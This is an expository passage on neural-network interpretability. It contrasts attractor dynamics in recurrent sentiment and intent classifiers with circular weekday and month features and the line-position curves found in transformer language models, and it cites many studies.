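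For a line attractor, the search finds many fixed or slow points along a curve. At each point, the Jacobian has one eigenvalue near 1, whose eigenvector points along the curve. The other eigenvalues lie well inside the unit circle, so displacements off the curve shrink quickly. A ring attractor shows the same pattern on a closed curve, and a plane attractor has two eigenvalues near 1.

An eigenvalue near 1 at a single point would not be enough to establish a line attractor, so the case also rests on the neighbouring fixed points and on what happens when researchers run the full network. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, note that the theorem that justifies the linear approximation does not apply if an eigenvalue has size exactly 1. For example, the updates h ← h − h³ and h ← h + h³ both have a fixed point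 at 0 with an eigenvalue of 1, but nearby states slowly move toward 0 under the first and away from it under the second.

### The line attractor in sentiment classifiers

The classic example from language is *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019). The networks read a review one word at a time and then judged it positive or negative from a weighted sum of the final state. The four architectures were a plain or "vanilla" recurrent network and three with gates that control how much of the old state to keep (LSTM, GRU and UGRNN). The training data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

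Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Its state has many dimensions, but two or three accounted for about 90% of the variation across 1,000 test reviews. That alone would be weak evidence of an attractor, as it is in brains, so they also tested how the state moves.

They held the input at zero, which is a reasonable choice because the zero vector is very close to the average of all the word vectors. Linearising around that average instead did not change their results. When they started the network from states it had visited while processing reviews and gave it no further input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The search then found about 500 approximate fixed points in each architecture. These points lay along a curve that ran in the direction the final weighted sum measures, so the state's position along the curve represented the network's prediction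 at that point in the review.

The cut-off for q was 10⁻⁸. Since q is the squared distance the state moves in one step, divided by the number of units, a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step at points below the cut-off. Even if it drifted in one direction at that rate over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, it would change by less than 0.02 in total.

The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two of about 100, which correspond to eigenvalues of roughly 0.999 and 0.99. All the others decayed faster. If the first word of a 175-word review moves the state along the slowest direction, about 84% of that movement remains at the end, compared with about 17% along the next two. The slowest direction also lined up with the curve of fixed points, as the signature requires. But it is less clearly separated from the rest than in a textbook line attractor,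 and Maheswaranathan and colleagues accept that several slow directions probably contribute.

A second Jacobian measures how the state responds to each input word. Words such as "amazing" and "great" move the state toward the positive end of the line, "bad" and "horrible" move it toward the negative end, and neutral words hardly move it. Because shifts along the line persist almost unchanged, the timing of a word matters little, and the network in effect counts positive and negative words and compares the totals.

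This explanation fits the accuracy figures. A simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on the Yelp reviews, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and it beat all four recurrent networks on the IMDB reviews. The linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors built up over many steps, and a fully linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately. The vanilla network trained on Yelp was an exception to the general pattern because it had an unstable oscillation.

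### How "not" pushes the state off the line

Counting words cannot explain how a network processes "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words in each Yelp review. The accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4%, so the network was evidently using word order.

They found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line rather than along it. The state returns to the line over 5 to 10 steps, and until it does, the network responds differently to the words that follow. After "not", negative words move the verdict in a more positive direction than they otherwise would, and positive words in a more negative one. After "extremely", both have a stronger effect.

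Almost all of these deflections lay in a single plane, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words in its two directions, which correspond to eigenvalues of about 0.68 and 0.79, well inside the unit circle. The speed of the return to the line determines how long "not" affects the words that follow, so the return does more than correct errors. To check this, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the state in this plane at every step. The network stopped adjusting for context but still added up positive and negative words.

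They also added the mechanism to the simple word-counting classifier, by including modifier words whose effects fade with distance and giving extra weight to words at the start and end of a review. This raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.6% to 95.6%, close to the GRU's 95.8%. The vanilla network showed little sign of the mechanism, and shuffling the words did not hurt its accuracy.

### Tasks with more than two answers

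With more than two categories, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained networks to sort news articles into three topics and found a triangle of slow points, with one corner for each topic. The shape has two dimensions rather than three because the network only needs to track how the topics compare, and equal evidence for all three doesn't change that comparison. The Jacobians had two slow directions, both in the plane of the triangle, while displacements in nearly all other directions decayed within a few words. They found that, in general, N unordered categories give N − 1 dimensions. They call a state fixed if it stays approximately in place for about the length of a typical text.

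That pattern does not hold for every classification task. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues studied networks that sort short requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or getting the weather. The networks' final states formed seven distinct clusters, one for each intent. Searches from more than 25,000 starting states found three to five stable points, depending on the network, along with a number of saddles. They did not find the six-dimensional continuum of slow points that the earlier work would suggest, or the seven point attractors that the clusters might suggest.

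One GRU had only three stable points, so unless the search missed some, at least four of its seven clusters had no attractor of their own. The positions of the final states therefore did not reveal the attractors. The requests are only a few words long, so the network probably produces its output before its state settles.

### What the method presupposes

Fixed-point analysis assumes that every step applies the same update map F. Otherwise, a state that satisfies F(h, x) = h can still move at the next step. For example, the update h ← 0.5h + 1 leaves h = 2 unchanged, but if the next update is h ← 0.5h + 3, the state moves to 4. Time constants depend on the same assumption, because λᵗ describes the decay only if each step multiplies the displacement by the same λ. It is not obvious whether a transformer's layers can meet this condition, because each layer has its own weights.

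The state must also feed back into the map. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, call a computation dynamical if its internal state evolves under a transition rule and influences future outputs. They call a feedforward network static because it maps an input to an output and carries nothing over to the next evaluation. If a static map's output is not fed back as input, F(h) = h means only that two vectors happen to be equal. If the output and input differ in dimension, the equation is undefined.

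Third, researchers must be able to hold the input constant while the state changes. This is easy in a recurrent network because x and h enter the update separately. But the result describes the network under a constant input, which it may never receive in practice. Real reviews don't repeat the average word 175 times, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues needed a separate analysis of how actual words move the state. Sussillo and Barak left the analysis of fixed points during a changing input as a possible extension.

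Finally, researchers must be able to repeat the update as often as they like. A time constant of 1,000 words is calculated from the Jacobian of a single step, but it describes behavior over a run much longer than the average review. In a recurrent network, researchers can test such a prediction by running the network for longer, as Sussillo and Barak did when they followed the slow drift for 1,000 seconds. If a system stops after a fixed number of steps, researchers can still calculate the eigenvalues of each step's Jacobian, but they can't run the system long enough to see whether the state would settle.

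## What are the circles for days and months in transformers, and what produces them?

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) showed that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on closed loops inside the language models GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. All three are standard transformers, which run each layer once, so the loops arise without the repeated update that fixed-point analysis requires.

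### How researchers found the circles

Many researchers had assumed that a language model represents every concept as a single direction. Engels and colleagues wanted to know when a feature really needs more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this, so a map position is two features rather than one.
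- The parts are never active together. If each breed of dog has its own direction, a text about a poodle activates one direction and leaves the others at zero.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it in either way. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates constrain each other (on a circle of radius 1, if one is 1, the other must be 0) and because most of its points have two non-zero coordinates however you rotate the axes. Real data only approximately fit this definition, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely each feature fits it.

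Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could rebuild any point in a plane from two directions, but it would need both for almost every point. Its training penalises using many directions at once, so it tends to learn many directions spread around the circle and use only a few for each point. Neighbouring directions are similar, so the researchers grouped an autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) and plotted what each group rebuilt.

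"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups by hand. It found loops for days and months, and an arc for the years of the twentieth century. The day and month groups ranked 9th and 28th of the 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. It also inspected about 2,000 groups from layer 8 of Mistral 7B and found loops for days and months again, but no other clear case. Mistral's loops also included some related words in sensible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

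The loops show up best in the second and third principal components, the directions of second- and third-greatest variation. The first component measures how strongly the feature is present. The loop's radius changes with this strength, so the full shape is more like a cone, which the flat plots don't show. The mouse's head-direction states also spread over a cone in non-REM sleep, so this detail doesn't distinguish a transformer from a brain circuit either.

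### Do the models use them?

Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts combined every starting day with every interval from one to seven days, and every starting month with every interval from one to twelve months.

| Model | Weekday problems correct, of 49 | Month problems correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
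| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so a neat circle is not evidence that a model can calculate with it.

For the two larger models, they tested whether the circle affects the answer. They first found a plane in which the vectors at the day's token lie close to a circle, with the days at equal angles. For the prompt about Monday, whose correct answer is Wednesday, they then moved the vector from Monday's place on the circle to Friday's. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts, so the only information left about the starting day was its position on the circle. If later layers read the day from that position, the answer should change to Sunday.

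Intervening on the circle in the early layers generally changed the model's answer. The effect was almost as large as that of replacing the whole vector with one from a real Friday prompt, especially for weekdays. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.58 higher than the original on average, a gap that makes one answer about 13 times as probable as the other. Using the circle from the sparse autoencoder instead gave a gap of 2.01. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last position in the prompt.

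This is good evidence that later layers read the day from the circle, but it doesn't show how they get from Friday to Sunday. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer, at the last position in layer 25 of Mistral, after subtracting what the starting day and the number of days could explain. They suggested the model might use trigonometry to compute the answer, as small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic do. Such a computation would be the closest thing to moving a bump around a ring.

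### August plus six

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a related model, traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" within one forward pass and found a different method.

1. At the token "August", the month has its place on a circle of months.
2. Before the MLP of layer 18, information about both August and six has reached the last position.
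3. That MLP adds 8 and 6 to make 14.
4. Later layers convert 14 to February. A circle of months appears at the last position only in layers 22 to 25.

The main evidence comes from transplanting activity between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. When they moved activity from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14. Across transplants in this second direction, the model never output a month, and it output the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting an error in which 14 comes out as 114.

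The number 14 is itself represented on circles, but not on one with twelve places. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, the interpretability company whose researchers took part in the study, works through the example of 6 + 8. A circle with two places records only whether a number is odd or even, so 6, 8 and their sum are all at 0. On a circle with five places, 6 is at 1 and 8 is at 3, so the sum is at 4. On a circle with ten places, the sum is also at 4. These three results fit 4, 14 and 24 equally well, but on a circle with twenty places, 14 is at 14 while 4 and 24 are both at 4.

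About 0.2% of the neurons in the layer's MLP, 28 in total, perform most of this computation. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answers by altering its position on these number circles, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. Goodfire therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

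A ring attractor would get from August to February differently. With twelve months on the ring, neighbours would be 30 degrees apart, and an input would push the bump of activity through September, October and so on until it had turned 180 degrees. *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks* (2026) describes recurrent networks that work roughly this way, using learned connections to push a bump along a ring to the next item in a sequence. In a simulated ring of 25 neurons, *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) finds that rotation is the easiest change to make to the activity.

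Two of Feucht and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with rotation on a twelve-month ring. First, a bump on such a ring would be in the same place, September, for sums of 9 and 21. In Llama, transplants from questions with these sums produced different numbers, so at layer 18 the model had not yet removed the extra 12. Second, for offsets of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions and 92% of weekday questions correctly, and most of the errors came when the answer had to pass the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. Rotation would treat the step from December to January like any other, whereas a model that adds first and converts afterwards has extra work to do when the sum exceeds 12. Transplants revealed the correct sum for 63% of the month questions the model got wrong, including "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30.

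Feucht and colleagues studied only forward steps in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. Mistral 7B may do something closer to rotation. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the month circle seems to hold the question and later the answer, while the calculation happens elsewhere.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A ring attractor has a stable state at every angle, but there are only seven days. Engels and colleagues noted that their weekday vectors clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To test whether vectors could fall in the gaps, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The vector for the early phrase moved toward Sunday and the vector for the late one moved toward Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

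Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that interpretation after repeating the test in Llama 3.1 8B with 22 clock times on each day. The shifts were real but at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. The model did represent clock time, but mostly along a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle.

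Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. Their vectors moved from one of the two days toward the centre, rather than around the circle toward the other day.

Gupta and colleagues then examined nearly 50,000 short excerpts of ordinary web text, each ending in the name of a day. At first the vectors for each day looked widely scattered. To find out why, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, and found that the preceding words mostly shifted the vectors for all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven separate clusters. The arcs between the days therefore seem to stay largely empty unless a researcher steers a vector into them.

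They conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. This may not hold for every circular feature, since the names of the days are already discrete. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

### Why similarity alone produces a circle

The circular arrangement follows if the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, so we don't need any dynamics to explain it.

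Suppose a day has similarity 1 with itself, 0.6 with the days on either side, 0.2 with days two steps away and 0 with days three steps away. The first three rows of the similarity matrix, with columns from Monday to Sunday, are:

Monday: 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6

Tuesday: 0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.2

Wednesday: 0.2, 0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of seven numbers, one per day, that the matrix multiplies by a constant. If the matrix's entries are the dot products of seven vectors, its eigenvectors give the coordinates that a principal component plot would show.

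A cosine that completes one cycle per week is such a list. Starting from Monday, its values are 1, 0.623, −0.223, −0.901, −0.901, −0.223 and 0.623. Multiplying them by the entries in Monday's row and adding up gives

1 + 0.6 × (0.623 + 0.623) + 0.2 × (−0.223 − 0.223) = 1.659

The same calculation with Tuesday's row gives 1.034, which is 1.659 times Tuesday's value of 0.623. It works for every row because the two days that lie d steps before and after a day at angle θ contribute in proportion to

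cos(θ + dα) + cos(θ − dα) = 2 cos(dα) cos θ

where α is a seventh of a full turn. Each such pair adds a multiple of cos θ, so the total is a multiple of cos θ as well. A sine works in the same way and has the same eigenvalue, 1.659.

The matrix has five other eigenvectors. One gives every day the same value, and researchers remove it when they subtract the average vector before plotting. The other four are cosine and sine pairs that go round two and three times per week, with eigenvalues of 0.373 and 0.168 respectively. The once-a-week pair has the largest eigenvalue of the three pairs because days are less similar the further apart they are. It supplies the first two principal components, with the cosine as one coordinate and the sine as the other. The seven days land in calendar order on a circle of radius 0.69, 51.4 degrees apart, although nothing in the calculation changes over time.

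Real text has roughly the symmetry that this requires. "Monday" appears near "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than near other days, as Goodfire's *manifold steering* notes. Word embeddings learn one fixed vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that if this frequency, corrected for how common each word is, depends only on how far apart two days or months are in the cycle, the vectors consist of cosine and sine pairs like those above. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia arranged the months in a circle that closely matched the one inside a large language model. A word embedding is a look-up table with no state that could move, so its circle cannot be an attractor.

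The symmetry is only approximate in practice. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) measured it for the months in 17 million words of Wikipedia, after filtering out most uses of "may" as a verb. The two leading eigenvalues, which would be equal under perfect symmetry, were 2.17 and 1.59. This difference stretches the circle into an oval about 17% longer than it is wide.

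The theory predicts that the smaller pairs bend the loops out of a flat plane. In the seven-day example, the twice-a-week pair puts the days on a second circle, with about half the radius of the first, in dimensions that a flat plot leaves out. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) replots the features from Engels and colleagues in three dimensions and shows that the loops for days and months in Mistral 7B do bend up and down. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as historical years, Karkada and colleagues derive an open, rippled curve instead, and researchers have found curves of this kind for position in a line of text.

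### Stability and even spacing without dynamics

The month circle also survives damage, as an attractor might, but no process has to repair it, because many words carry the same seasonal information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues left out the ambiguous "May" and removed all the statistics on how often the other months occur near one another. The embeddings still placed those months in a circle in the right order.

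Such overlaps can even help a network. In the networks that *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines, the vector for "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas" when both words are present. If "Christmas" is absent, the contributions of the twelve months nearly cancel.

Circular features also share even spacing with ring attractors. Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates and the number of days between them. They prove that if the values correspond continuously to directions, and cosine similarity falls in a regular way as nearby values get further apart, then distances along the curve formed by those directions are proportional to distances between the values. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, distance along the loop of calendar dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. Khona and Fiete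 expect this proportionality, called isometry, in a circuit that integrates a velocity signal. The calendar loop has it without any such signal, so isometry in a language model is not evidence of an integrator.

Karkada and colleagues' proofs cover word embeddings, but a transformer does more than look up embeddings. If a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this change. A simpler explanation than movement toward an attractor is that attention brings in the context that separates the month from the verb.

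### The same symmetry in a ring attractor

The connections in the head-direction model also form a circulant matrix, because they depend only on the angle between two neurons' preferred directions. In the earlier ring of six neurons with J₁ = 4, one neuron's tuned connections are 4, 2, −2, −4, −2 and 2. Multiplying them by the cosine values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5 and adding the products gives 12, so the cosine is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 12. The uniform inhibition J₀ doesn't affect this, because the cosine's values add up to zero. *Non-Hermitian Quasi-Localization and Ring Attractor Neural Networks* (2018) states more generally that the eigenvectors of a ring attractor's connections are sines and cosines as long as the connections have no random variation.

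Both matrices therefore lead to circular plots, but only the ring attractor continually passes its activity through its connection matrix. This feedback sustains the bump. The similarity matrix for the days is a summary that researchers calculate from text or from a model's vectors, and no layer of the transformer multiplies its state by it. Training gradually brings a model's vectors into a circle by changing the weights, but it ends before the model answers a question about August.

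### What researchers call the circles

None of the main papers on these features calls them attractors. Engels and colleagues call them "circular features" and "circular representations", and Modell and colleagues call them "representation manifolds" and "loops". Karkada and colleagues use "circles" and "manifolds", while Feucht and colleagues use "circular geometry" for the months and "Fourier features" for the number circles. Gupta and colleagues come closest to the neuroscientists' term with "weekday ring", their name for a closed curve fitted through the average vectors for the seven days.

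Calling these features attractors would therefore make a claim beyond what the papers found. It would imply that the model's later layers move a weekday vector back to the circle if it is pushed off. "Ring attractor" would also imply that those layers do not move a vector that has been pushed along the circle to halfway between Monday and Tuesday. If the weekdays are seven discrete states, seven point attractors would be the more natural hypothesis.

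## How can a transformer track position without a state that persists?

The day or month that a circular feature represents appears in the text, but a token doesn't contain its own position in a line, and that position changes with every token. An animal walking in the dark faces a similar problem, which neuroscientists usually explain with an attractor that stores the animal's position and updates it with each movement. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a different solution in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic.

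They studied how the model decides where to end a line. Emails and source code often have a maximum line width, and a model that continues such a text has to match it. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters, and the last line ends in "also called" and has reached 42. The word "tin" would bring it to 46, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should first output a newline, the character that ends a line. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out the length of the current line, the maximum width and the length of the next word.

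### Ten features and one curve

Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on ordinary prose rewrapped to widths between 15 and 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line. The researchers then looked for features that tracked the character count, the number of characters since the last newline.

The researchers found ten features that track the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, for example from about 35 to 55 characters or from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. Usually two features are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them, so ten features can represent 150 counts.

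The same information also forms a twisting curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie in order along this curve. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The curve's two ends don't meet, so it is not a circle. But like the weekday loop, which bends out of its plane, it ripples because nearby values have similar vectors and distant values do not.

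A curve is a better way to store so many counts than a straight line, because all the vectors can have similar lengths. On a straight line, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1 to keep neighbouring counts a fixed distance apart. The model can also rotate a curve to compare one count with another.

### How attention heads build the count

Each attention layer contains several heads, which are separate copies of the attention operation with their own parameters. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average. This makes counting awkward, because averaging the lengths of the tokens in a line does not give their total length.

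The heads in Haiku's first layer (layer 0) track position without a persistent state by using the last newline as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends almost entirely to the newline. After that, its attention spreads over the most recent tokens, and eventually the newline falls out of range. The share of attention on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed since the newline.

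One head attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. The average token has about four characters, so while the head attends to the newline, its output favours a count of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. If we take the upper end of its range, the current token must be at least 4 + 8 = 12 tokens into the line once the head no longer attends to the newline at all, so its output then favours about 48. The head adjusts its estimate up if the tokens in its range are longer than average and down if they are shorter.

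Each head's estimate is coarse, and its output varies almost along a straight line. But the heads switch over at different distances from the newline and write in different directions, so their sum traces a curve. Gurnee and colleagues measured the sum's accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The sum of five heads in layer 0 reached 0.93, and the sum of eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97.

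Later heads compare the count with the line width. Each newline token carries a similar representation of the length of the line it ended. A "boundary head" rotates one curve relative to the other so that a count of, say, 45 matches a width slightly above 45. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the current line is nearly full. Several boundary heads use different offsets, because one head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Finally, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the word it is about to predict.

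The rotation resembles the way a velocity signal shifts the bump of activity in a ring attractor. But a boundary head's offset is fixed in its weights, and the head uses it to compare two values, not to update a stored one.

### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues edited the model's representation of the count in the prompt that ends with "also called". In three adjacent early layers, at the last two tokens, they subtracted the average vector for a count of 42 and added the average for another count. They kept the count at "also" six below the count at "called" so that the two remained consistent. The edit changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions that contain the curve. In a separate test, removing those dimensions from one early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next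 token was a newline.

Gurnee and colleagues also inserted "@@" into the same prompt without changing the line's length. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks the start of a section, so it is a sensible place to start counting from. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. They did so in this prompt, and the model no longer predicted the newline properly.

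Most of the 180 character pairs tested had a much smaller effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it were mostly associated with code, such as ">>" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention away from the usual targets also tended to change the newline's probability more. This is good evidence that the prediction depends on what the heads attend to, but it doesn't rule out a stored count, which would also go wrong if "@@" reset it the way the start of a line does.

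### Do other models have the curve?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models whose weights anyone can download. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged. At each layer, it also fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the vector's entries that estimates the position in the line.

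| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 | 95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for Gemma 3 models) | 0.49 | 18 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for GPT-2 models) | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

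The stronger models have smooth, ordered curves like Haiku's, but the replication failed in several places. GPT-2 seldom predicted the newline and had a ragged curve. Size doesn't explain this, since the largest GPT-2 scored 20% and the smaller Pythia-410m scored 64%. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. A readable position doesn't guarantee good performance. The probe worked slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, although the smaller model predicted far fewer newlines. The best layer was never one of the first two, whereas Haiku has an accurate count after two layers. T-Tech didn't alter the curve to see whether the predictions changed too, so its results show that position is present but not that the models use it.

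T-Tech's plots can also make the curve look like a ring. In the first two components, the points for Llama 3.1 8B turn steadily in one direction, and a linear fit to their angles predicts a full circle after about 155 positions. The lines of text were 150 characters long, so the curve probably nearly closes because of the range of positions plotted, and this doesn't mean that the model treats position as circular.

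In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in other ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For the column of a table and the nesting depth of brackets, one component captured more than 90% of the variation among the averages. Indentation needed two or three components, and the size of a number needed four or five, with no clear order along them.

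The bracket result is weaker than it sounds. The probes were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on new data, where chance was about 9%. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 was clearly different, so one component could capture most of the variation without separating the other depths well. Bassi and Tomar also tested only whether changing these directions caused errors in their probes, not whether it changed what the models wrote.

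A small transformer trained only on line breaks gives clearer evidence that the curve matters. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, found that the curve appeared quite suddenly during training, at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count dimensions had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

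### Updating a stored value and computing it again

Animals can track their position from their own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, simulated this in a network modelled on grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. The network received only the animal's speed and direction, and this input shifted a repeating pattern of activity across a sheet of neurons. Without noise, a network of about 10,000 neurons was off by less than 15 centimetres after 20 minutes and 260 metres of movement.

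When the neurons fired randomly around their average rates, the network lost track of the animal's position much sooner. The pattern drifted even when the animal stood still, and after about 400 seconds it had typically moved by half its spacing, enough to blur the grid. As in a ring attractor, nothing corrected the noise that moved the pattern along the attractor.

For a ring, the variance of such drift is proportional to elapsed time divided by the number of neurons, T/N. Khona and Fiete generalise this to KT/N for an attractor with K dimensions. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it doubles when the time quadruples. Burak and Fiete's network would stay accurate for only about 100 seconds if it had a quarter as many neurons. An animal can cancel the accumulated error when it sees a landmark.

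For characters in a line, path integration would mean adding the length ℓ(t) of each new token to the previous count:

c(t) = c(t − 1) + ℓ(t)

The alternative is to compute the count afresh at every token. If the last newline was at position s, then

c(t) = ℓ(s + 1) + ℓ(s + 2) + … + ℓ(t)

The two formulas give the same answer unless an error occurs. Suppose a line begins with tokens of 4, 6, 3, 5 and 7 characters, and an experimenter adds 10 to the count at the third token.

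| Token | Length | True count | Updating a stored count | Computing it afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | **23** | **23** |
| 4 | 5 | 18 | **28** | 18 |
| 5 | 7 | 25 | **35** | 25 |

The error at the third token lasts until the next newline if the count is stored, but affects only that token if the count is recomputed at each token. Small random errors also persist in a stored count. If each token adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 character, a stored count is typically off by 6 characters after 36 tokens, compared with 1 character for a recomputed count.

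The fresh count in the last column recovers quickly because the text still specifies the right answer, as the input did for the feedforward region in the earlier example. A line attractor would instead preserve the error, because a wrong count that still lies on the curve is displaced along it.

In a real model, errors that grow along a line would not be enough to tell the two schemes apart. Haiku's features cover wider ranges at higher counts, which could come from drift or from fresh estimates that get worse as the line gets longer. Fresh estimates can get worse in this way because the heads rely on average token lengths. A forward pass contains no random firing, so an integrator in a transformer would accumulate approximation errors rather than the noise described by KT/N.

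### Why Haiku cannot be updating its count at every token

Each transformer layer updates a token's vector using earlier tokens' vectors only as they were before that layer. Passing a running total from one token to the next therefore takes another layer each time. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this limit for state tracking in general. At four characters per token, a line of 150 characters has about 37 tokens. Yet a linear probe can already read the count from Haiku with an R² of 0.985 after two layers, enough to pass a total along at most twice. Even layer 18, the deepest of T-Tech's best layers, is too early for 37 updates.

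This rules out one update per token, but not all reuse of earlier results. Gurnee and colleagues found that the heads in layer 1 also use the estimates that layer 0 made at the tokens they attend to. Corrupting one token's count just after layer 0 could therefore change the layer 1 estimates at later tokens, in proportion to how strongly those tokens attend to the corrupted one. It could not change the layer 0 estimates at later tokens, because they depend only on the original token vectors. Haiku's result should therefore be close to the last column of the table, with a small error that spreads to some nearby tokens.

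### Has anyone run the corruption test?

In their substitution experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count at the last two tokens of the prompt and measured only the next prediction, which would be the same under both schemes. Distinguishing the schemes would require changing the count in the middle of a line and measuring it several tokens later. No published study appears to have done this for line breaking, but researchers have run versions of this test on other counting tasks.

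In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to read between 1 and 20 tokens and then output the same number of response tokens. Partway through one sequence, they replaced a network's state with its state from another sequence. If the network then continued as in the other sequence, the state contained everything it needed, but if it carried on as before, it was working from the earlier tokens.

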